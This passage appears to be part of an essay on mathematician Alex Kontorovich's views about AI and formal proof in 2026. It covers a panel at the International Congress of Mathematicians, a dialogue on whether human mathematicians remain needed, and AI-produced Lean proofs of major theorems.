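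Canonical definitions also make AI-written proofs easier to check. On July 11 Buzzard received a 12-page argument by Sol that answered a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry from Alexander Grothendieck. He refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Another AI model, Fable, produced one of 1,076 lines within four hours. Its main statement used only concepts from Mathlib, so he could trust that they had their usual mathematical meanings, and he needed less than five minutes to convince himself that the answer was right.

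The largest AI-written proof so far has divided opinion on how much canonization matters. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Asher, who wants AI to formalize all known mathematics, still thinks this proof would be hard to build on, because it covers the background theory only in the special cases it needs. Buzzard told Anthropic that such output is "now robust enough to be built upon", since the proof itself has many layers. The layers show only that Claude could build on its own earlier work, and a person or a different project might still have to redo the definitions first.

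The people producing the code mostly treat canonization as a separate job still to be done. In June, slides from Meta (2026) on a 500,000-line formalization of 26 textbooks listed turning the code into reusable infrastructure as a next step. In November, *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) addressed mathematicians who want to verify their own results, not those who want to write curated code for Mathlib. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomed a large coordinated effort but warned that a rushed one would probably "do lasting damage".

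### The panel in Philadelphia

Kontorovich gave a 25-minute online talk, *Interactions of AI with research math and formalization*, for the Newton Institute in Cambridge on March 31, 2026. Its abstract mentions only "some ongoing experiments" with using AI and formalization in research. His remarks that July are much better documented. On July 26 the podcast *The Joy of Why* recorded an episode before an audience at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and Quanta Magazine published the transcript as *Live from ICM 2026* (2026). The hosts were the physicist Janna Levin and Steven Strogatz, who had interviewed Kontorovich in 2020. The other guests were Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study and Ravi Vakil of Stanford, president of the American Mathematical Society. They hardly mentioned formal proof.

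Levin began with the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kontorovich said it no longer interested him, because he could "push a button on GPT 5.6" and get a perfect score. He recalled predicting that no AI model would win gold that summer, because no one would bother to enter one. The forecast in his essay had been less firm, allowing for open-source entrants. His remark about GPT 5.6 supports his reason for the forecast, that the contest had become too easy. But no one on stage said which companies, if any, had entered in 2026, so we can't tell from the discussion whether the forecast came true.

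He was more interested in the Erdős problems in the mathematician Thomas Bloom's database. He had argued in his essay that many open problems might be solvable with known techniques. As a rough estimate, he said that if AI tries 1,000 problems and solves 1%, "that's 10 good papers a year", which would be a fantastic career for a mathematician.

Within three months this hit rate looked low. On October 6 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 major open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted. At that rate Kontorovich's 1,000 problems would yield about 59 solutions.

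A hit rate is useful only if someone can tell which results are correct. Kontorovich acknowledged on stage that some announced solutions were partial and others "complete abject nonsense", but he did not repeat his 2025 argument that formal proof is the remedy. Levin worried that checking AI proofs could take up too much of mathematicians' time. Vakil said he was already dreading the "AI slop" in his inbox and would not check it, because it wasn't fun. In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Buzzard wrote in November, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that OpenAI had since retracted three papers over a sign error, and that none had been formalized. Three papers are too few to prove much, but a sign error is the kind of mistake that first made Kontorovich want a program to check his work. Buzzard added that AI-written Lean code needs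 some tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on this release.

### What theorems are worth

Kontorovich called the unit distance counterexample brilliant but was most interested in what happened a week later. He said people had used the AI's ideas to settle the sum-product problem, which he described as completely unrelated. The problem concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from pairs of numbers in a finite set. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums but 42 different products, while the first ten powers of 2 give 19 products and 55 sums. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for a large set of *n* numbers, at least one of the two totals must be close to *n*². According to Kontorovich, the conjecture turned out to be false. He hoped this was the start of a golden age in which mathematicians learn "all kinds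 of amazing mathematics" from AI.

People could reuse the ideas in the unit distance proof because they could read it. Mathematicians with early access checked the argument before OpenAI announced it, and well before anyone formalized it. Other AI-written proofs are much harder to learn from. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had solved the Riemann hypothesis using Claude. He presented the proof as millions of lines of Lean, with a short outline of the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes an expert who couldn't make sense of the outline: "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

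Kontorovich also denied that theorems have "intrinsic value in the universe". Mathematicians value them, he said, and for the moment AI companies do too, because proving a famous theorem is a good way to advertise a model. He expected the companies to move on fairly soon to things that bring value to the world, "which theorems do not, except for to mathematicians". He thought they would leave behind a fantastic tool.

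An article in Quanta Magazine (2026) soon made the same point about publicity, calling the solved Erdős problems "a series of PR coups" for technology companies. By the autumn, the companies showed no sign of losing interest. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October results, promised better citations and exposition in future releases. Kontorovich gave no date for his prediction, so he may still be right.

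His claim about value seems at odds with an example he gave a few minutes later. For 2,000 years mathematicians wondered whether Euclid's fifth postulate, about parallel lines, follows from the other four. He called this the "most esoteric, useless thing", but said it eventually led to Einstein's general theory of relativity. If so, some theorems do come to matter to non-mathematicians, though nobody can predict which ones.

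He told that story to support Venkatesh, who had questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. Venkatesh thinks of his own work as storytelling, in which he explores a landscape and asks how to describe it in a way that engages his colleagues. Proofs are "part of the grammar". Vakil agreed, and said that Fermat's Last Theorem is far more interesting than Goldbach's conjecture because it belongs to a long, rich story. On this view, the many AI proofs threaten mathematics less than they seem to, because a proof without a story has never had much value. Venkatesh hoped that AI would lead mathematicians to embrace their subject as one of the humanities as well as a science.

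Vakil was more worried about politics. He feared that people would use AI as "a Trojan horse for anti-intellectualism", a pretext for cutting graduate programs and research funding on the grounds that students can just ask a model. He said the cuts had already begun. This is a problem for Kontorovich's position too, because if mathematicians say theorems are valuable only to mathematicians, a government may decide not to pay for them. When an audience member asked how to make the public case for mathematics, Vakil pointed to its value to the economy and to the careers of students who never become mathematicians.

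### Learning and understanding

Kontorovich had noticed that test scores in his own courses now had two peaks instead of forming a single bell curve. One group of students asked AI to explain whatever confused them, where he would once have waited five days for a professor's office hours, and they learned faster. The other group had AI do the homework and then failed the test. He tried to dissuade them by comparing this to taking a forklift to the gym. He gave no figures for the scores, and the pattern alone can't show that the way students used AI caused the gap, since better students may be more likely to ask for explanations.

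Vakil thought the debate over pocket calculators had already settled the matter, because the best person with a calculator is also the best person without one. Kontorovich was less sure, arguing that Carl Friedrich Gauss might never have guessed the prime number theorem if he had not made his tables of primes by hand. He insisted that this was a loss, though one he would accept in exchange for the technology.

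Levin asked whether AI would ever understand mathematics. Kontorovich replied that he didn't know what "understands" means in this context, and had no idea whether AI would be conscious. He recalled Richard Feynman's remark that people learned to fly without flapping their wings like birds, and said that LLMs use a different mechanism to do a small part of what mathematicians do. He said he wants to learn new mathematics every day and will use AI as long as it helps. If it doesn't, he will go for a walk or play ball with his children.

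Strogatz then asked whether mathematics would still be fun once AI could do more than help. He expected it to solve problems better than people, ask questions they find interesting, and explain the answers better than Martin Gardner, who wrote about recreational mathematics. Vakil wanted evidence first, and offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer-winning novel within three years. Venkatesh accepted the premise for the sake of argument. He said he had met people much better at mathematics than he was in graduate school, and had been happy to spend his life on it anyway. But he went on to win a Fields Medal, and those people had left him plenty to discover, while Strogatz was asking about a world in which little would be left. Kontorovich did not answer the question.

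### Questions from the audience

The first questioner pointed out that private companies control the best models and that access increasingly depends on money, in a field that once needed only pen and paper. Kontorovich said that he belonged to one of several groups building open-source alternatives, and that the groups were behind but catching up and needed more resources. Free software would still cost money to run. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result in OpenAI's October release cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about as much, Kontorovich's career of 1,000 problems a year would cost between $100,000 and $1 million annually. OpenAI had also used an internal model that outside mathematicians could not run even if they paid.

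Another questioner asked whether anyone was trying to measure beauty or depth, so that people would know which of hundreds of AI proofs to read. Kontorovich was glad that mathematics doesn't rely on such metrics. He said the h-index, which scores researchers by how often others cite their papers, has almost no correlation with quality in his field, and that some Fields medalists have a score of about four. He added that his own opinion of a result can change as he learns more about it. That is a good reason to distrust a formula, but his answer doesn't give the questioner a way to choose which proofs to read.

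He took the same view of hiring. A student worried that those who avoided AI to train their minds would publish less and fall behind. Kontorovich answered that even before AI, publication counts and exam scores had mattered less than letters from professors who knew the applicant, and that he goes "straight to the letters". Vakil's department had started interviewing graduate school applicants, and Venkatesh was considering interviews for postdocs. Interviews are probably the better safeguard, because a professor who writes a letter may also be judging work that a student did with AI.

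Someone else asked whether mathematicians were losing their ability to think and not noticing, like frogs in slowly heating water. Vakil admitted that he sometimes settles for a summary when he would once have struggled with the paper for days. Kontorovich called himself "a Luddite… who loves AI" and said he still can't understand anything until he has printed it out and spread the pages across his desk.

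One question came from a graduate student, who feared that AI would solve all the easy problems on which beginners build their confidence. Strogatz suggested moving to new areas or to applied mathematics. Vakil shared the worry because he thought that models could now do a classic first project, adapting a theorem that works in one situation to a slightly different one.

Kontorovich replied that the main purpose of such a project is for the student to learn how the original theorem works, by changing it a little and seeing what breaks, rather than to produce a new theorem. Students can still do this with AI's help. He added that AI does not start work on its own; someone has to want the answer enough to ask for it, and "someone is paying the electric bill".

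This explains why the exercise would still be worth doing, but the student had also asked about getting started in a profession. A first project used to teach a beginner something and give them a new result to publish. If an AI already has the result, the beginner still learns something, but a hiring committee can't see that as easily as a paper. The electric bill doesn't protect the student either. By Kontorovich's account, the people paying it in 2026 were largely AI companies seeking publicity, and they had no need to leave the easy problems for anyone else.

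## Autumn 2026: would mathematicians be needed if AI could solve everything?

On October 14, less than three months after the Philadelphia panel, the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts published a much fuller answer from Kontorovich to students who were wondering whether to become mathematicians. *The Dialectical Theorem* (Koberda and Kontorovich, 2026) is based on a conversation he had about the question in Washington with Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia. It keeps the form of a dialogue but adds asides in square brackets. Koberda and Kontorovich used ChatGPT to tighten the text and look for weaknesses, and they state that humans wrote all of it.

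Graduate students were hearing from social media, their peers and some famous professors that "math is solved" and that they should leave while they could. Kontorovich decided to suppose that mathematics is solved. Under his Solved Axiom, AI alone can solve any problem that a human with AI can solve. The axiom reminded him of early "centaur" chess tournaments, in which each team was a person with a computer. The computers soon became so strong that a team usually lost if its human overruled the machine.

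Kontorovich does not believe that the Solved Axiom is true or will be in the foreseeable future. He granted it for the sake of argument, along with Koberda's additional assumptions that the AI explains its work better than any person could, that it chooses better research directions, and even that governments, charities and companies stop funding human research altogether. He wanted to show that there would still be demand for human mathematical expertise, and he promised to argue from what people are likely to choose, not what he hopes they choose.

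### The argument for human experts

His argument rests on three more axioms. The Value Axiom is that being able to think hard about something for a long time generally makes a person's life richer, though not necessarily in money. The Training Axiom is that studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to develop that ability, "the more abstract the better". The Learning Axiom is that most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people.

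If all three hold, some people will want to learn to think deeply, some of them will choose mathematics, and most of those will look for human teachers. The teachers must be experts, and someone has to train their successors. Kontorovich concluded that universities would keep hiring mathematicians. He defined a university by what it does, so his conclusion would still hold if new institutions replaced the present ones.

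His main evidence for the Learning Axiom is remote schooling during the COVID pandemic. Millions of children had live human teachers on a screen, and most of the children hated it. He also mentioned the failure of massive open online courses, an example Chris Connell suggested when commenting on a draft.

Neither example tells us much about AI tutors. The children had not chosen to learn remotely, they were cut off from their friends, and a person was still teaching them. Adults chose the online courses, but a recorded lecture cannot answer questions or adapt to a confused student, as an AI can. Kontorovich had said in July that some of his own students learned faster by asking AI for explanations. The examples are also better evidence that students want company than that they want professors. Students could meet to work through a course together and let an AI do the teaching.

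Koberda asked why, under such a broad assumption, an AI could not become better company than people, so that even someone who disliked AI felt it understood them better than their friends did. Kontorovich replied that people with enough drive might learn better from AI, but that most people lack it and would be happier with others around them. Koberda thought learning from people might need protection, while Kontorovich thought human nature would be protection enough. Kontorovich admitted that he could not derive the Learning Axiom from anything more basic, so his reply mostly restates it.

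The Training Axiom has even less support. Kontorovich cited Abraham Lincoln, who said he had studied Euclid until he could prove any proposition in the first six books, because he wanted to know what "demonstrate" meant. His account shows what Lincoln thought geometry had done for him, but doesn't compare geometry with law, philosophy or programming.

### How many mathematicians?

Even if every axiom is true, the argument shows only that some demand would survive, and that would still be true in a world with a twentieth of today's mathematicians. Similarly, people still play chess, hire coaches and follow the champions decades after computers overtook humans, but very few players make a living from it. Many mathematics departments also depend on teaching calculus to future engineers and economists, who may not want deep mathematics and might be content with an AI tutor.

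Kontorovich knew that his conclusion was weak, claiming only that the world "will not end". He also said he was extremely optimistic and expected demand for mathematicians to grow, because people would have so much new mathematics to digest and mathematicians' training would be so valuable. He deliberately left this prediction out of his argument. Koberda hoped Kontorovich was right but remained pessimistic about whether the institutions would last.

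Kontorovich's greatest fear was that many universities would close their mathematics departments at about the same time, so that one generation of mathematicians could no longer train the next. He pointed out that the University of Chicago had considered replacing much of its foreign language teaching with ChatGPT, though it apparently did not go ahead. He compared such a decision to letting children skip their times tables because calculators exist. The harm takes years to appear, but then others can see that the children who learned their tables did better. Universities that kept investing in mathematics would also do better, and the rest could then change their minds.

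Koberda answered that a process lasting decades could destroy the culture for good. Kontorovich agreed that this could happen if nearly everyone made the same bad choice, but thought it unlikely as long as each university president decided independently. This part of his argument is weak because university presidents read the same news and face similar budgets, and the loss of all outside research funding, which he had conceded, would hit every department at once.

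Koberda also saw a tension between the Value Axiom and the Solved Axiom. He asked why people would put up with years of frustration to follow one path through mathematics if AI already understood them all, when they might find a richer life elsewhere. Kontorovich said that mathematics was a very good training for clear thought that already exists, though not the only one.

Koberda wanted a firmer foundation and proposed what he called the Epistemic Axiom, that humans must keep enough deep understanding to think for themselves and to evaluate what AI produces. Kontorovich was happy to accept it if the Value Axiom followed from it. But the Epistemic Axiom is a claim about what people *ought* to preserve. Because people often fail to preserve what they ought to, it cannot support the prediction Kontorovich had promised about what they will choose.

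The Epistemic Axiom also affects his claim that theorems have value only to people. Koberda noted that without it, someone could say that theorems stored in a data center are useful because an AI might use them to develop technology that benefits humanity. In November he made the moral case openly. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, argue that each generation should keep human mathematics alive for the next, even if mathematical progress no longer needs people. This is the kind of argument for persuading society to pay that Kontorovich had said he didn't need.

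### What a paper no longer proves

The rest of the conversation is about how mathematicians should hire and train people. The argument is stronger here because it doesn't depend on AI being able to solve everything. For most of history, someone who wrote a good mathematical argument almost certainly understood it. There were exceptions, and Kontorovich joked about l'Hôpital, whose rule was really Bernoulli's. If anyone can get a perfect paper by pushing a button, a paper is no longer evidence that the person named on it understands it, though it may be as valuable to mathematics as ever.

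This was already happening. In late September, a coauthor of the November essay gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. He came to suspect that AI had produced the whole paper, but the disclosure at the end was too vague for him to tell. Quanta Magazine reported in November that about half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI. David Holmes, who cowrote a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed, told the magazine that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions. A new preprint server, Hexagon, now asks contributors how much of their paper they understand.

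Kontorovich argued that one of the main ways to show deep understanding of mathematics is to explain it aloud and respond coherently when experts probe it. He estimated that a difficult piece of mathematics takes three to five years to absorb, but that listeners can tell within three to five minutes of a job talk if the speaker hasn't done so. He therefore thought hiring committees should look for people who understand a lot of difficult mathematics and can communicate it, including in speech. He would still expect candidates to publish in good journals.

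Koberda warned that this could reward eloquence, especially that of native speakers, and that a few powerful people might decide whose "taste" counts. Kontorovich agreed and said confidence, looks and social ease were also irrelevant advantages. Neither had a full solution. Koberda suggested transparent standards and several evaluators, while Kontorovich expected departments that hired for the wrong qualities to fall in the rankings. Any such fall would come too late to help the candidates they had rejected, and the rankings might not reflect the decline if they were based on papers that AI can write.

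*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), an essay that Kontorovich cites with approval, proposes that hiring and graduate education rely more on sustained contact, including discussion, mentoring and collaborative work as well as talks and oral exams. This might reduce the problem, because a nervous speaker would have more than one hour to show what they know.

Kontorovich thought that PhD training itself could stay much the same. He described a typical five-year course as two years of classes, reading and exams, two years of research, and about nine months of writing up. The defense was usually an easy talk, because the written thesis had already shown that the student had done the work. With AI, the thesis no longer guarantees this, so the questioning has to become the real test. His advice, which he called the Dialectical Theorem, was to learn "a ton of math" in graduate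 school and face good-faith questions about it as often as possible. He said beginners need time to get used to this, since people outside mathematics seldom enjoy hearing that they are wrong.

### The forklift

The October conversation gives the whole of the forklift analogy that Kontorovich had used in July. It has three parts:

1. You need to move heavy pallets from a warehouse onto a truck, so you use a forklift.
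2. You want to learn to drive a forklift, so you practice by moving pallets around the warehouse.
3. You want to get stronger, so you go to the gym, load 200 pounds on the bench press, and have the forklift lift the bar 20 times.

Solving an open problem, or creating new mathematics for a thesis, is like loading the truck. Learning to prompt an AI is like practicing with the forklift, and Kontorovich didn't want PhD programs to spend class time on it because he expected students to learn it on their own. Having AI do the homework is as absurd as using the forklift to lift weights at the gym. But a student can still ask AI to explain a lecture or supply more practice problems, just as someone at the gym can ask it for a training plan.

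Koberda thought that a student's real task was to get strong, stay strong, and move pallets of gym weights out of the warehouse, all at the same time. Someone who has become strong doesn't have to empty the warehouse by hand but does have to keep exercising, and the right amount of exercise differs from person to person. He distinguished "premature" from "productive" offloading of mental work and said students should learn the difference with their advisors.

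His amendment fixes a flaw in the original analogy. Kontorovich grouped thesis research with the truck, where using the forklift is fine, but students have traditionally developed much of their ability by working on a thesis. If AI does the research, they lose that training. Koberda said support was growing for dividing training into a mode without AI and a mode in which students may use it.

Kontorovich said it was easy to tell when you were cheating yourself, because an angel on one shoulder and a devil on the other "both speak very clearly". Koberda suspected that only a trained mathematician could tell so easily, and Kontorovich conceded the point. His graduate students sometimes brought him arguments from AI that they had barely questioned, and he could tell because they had not considered the basic questions he asked.

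They ended with advice. Kontorovich told students to explain a theorem at the blackboard without notes, and to have friends ask why each hypothesis is necessary, what happens in particular examples and where the proof might break down. Koberda suggested returning to an argument a few days after an AI has explained it and trying to reconstruct it alone. The advice also included going to seminars, colloquia and conferences and asking questions there. Koberda added that departments have to give students places to make mistakes without feeling that every conversation is an exam.

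### Two proofs that tested his forecasts

During this discussion, AI was overtaking the expectations in Kontorovich's 2025 essay. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* described Claude's 11-day run as largely autonomous, so Claude hardly needed the human helper in Kontorovich's plan for quasi-autoformalization. He had also thought that Mathlib would need 5 to 10 years to cover many core areas well enough for research. Claude built the theory missing from Mathlib as it went, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

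Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is not a library, and the company says the code is "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard reported that it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, though it has only about six times as many lines. He still had work to do under his five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof. He had promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof, so canonization remained a separate job. He had already been 99.9% sure that the theorem was proved, and he thought mathematicians had learned essentially nothing new about it from the formalization, but a great deal about how quickly AI could now check research.

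Kontorovich's clearest wrong prediction was about the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2025 he fully expected to remain formidable even for sophisticated AI. Little more than a year later, on November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, about 17 million lines of Lean. David Bessis had come closer, warning in April that an AI company might produce a 2-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis within a year, as he recalls in *Beyond the theorem economy* (2026).

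Kontorovich's main argument of 2025, that mathematicians would need formal proof however good AI became, held up much better. Experts believed Alpöge's result because of Lean. A day after the announcement, the Mathlib Initiative and the Lean organization that Kontorovich advises certified that the code proves the standard statement of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors.

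Nobody could yet explain the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide that had reached 265 pages by November 22, but it still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove outright. In 2023 Kontorovich had imagined people struggling to understand a million-line proof of this theorem, perhaps with another AI to explain it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) reports that others soon cut the Lean code to 300,000 lines, then compressed it as far as they could, to 76,000. Shorter code is quicker to check, but compressing it this much usually makes it harder to read.

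The October conversation came too early to include Kontorovich's reaction to the Riemann proof, but the proof does not refute his doubts about the Solved Axiom. Alpöge guided Claude for months, although he wrote that it had "far outpaced" him near the finish. In Quanta's view, his expertise had been necessary. The results OpenAI released in October are closer to what the axiom describes. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) states that most of them came from a single prompt.
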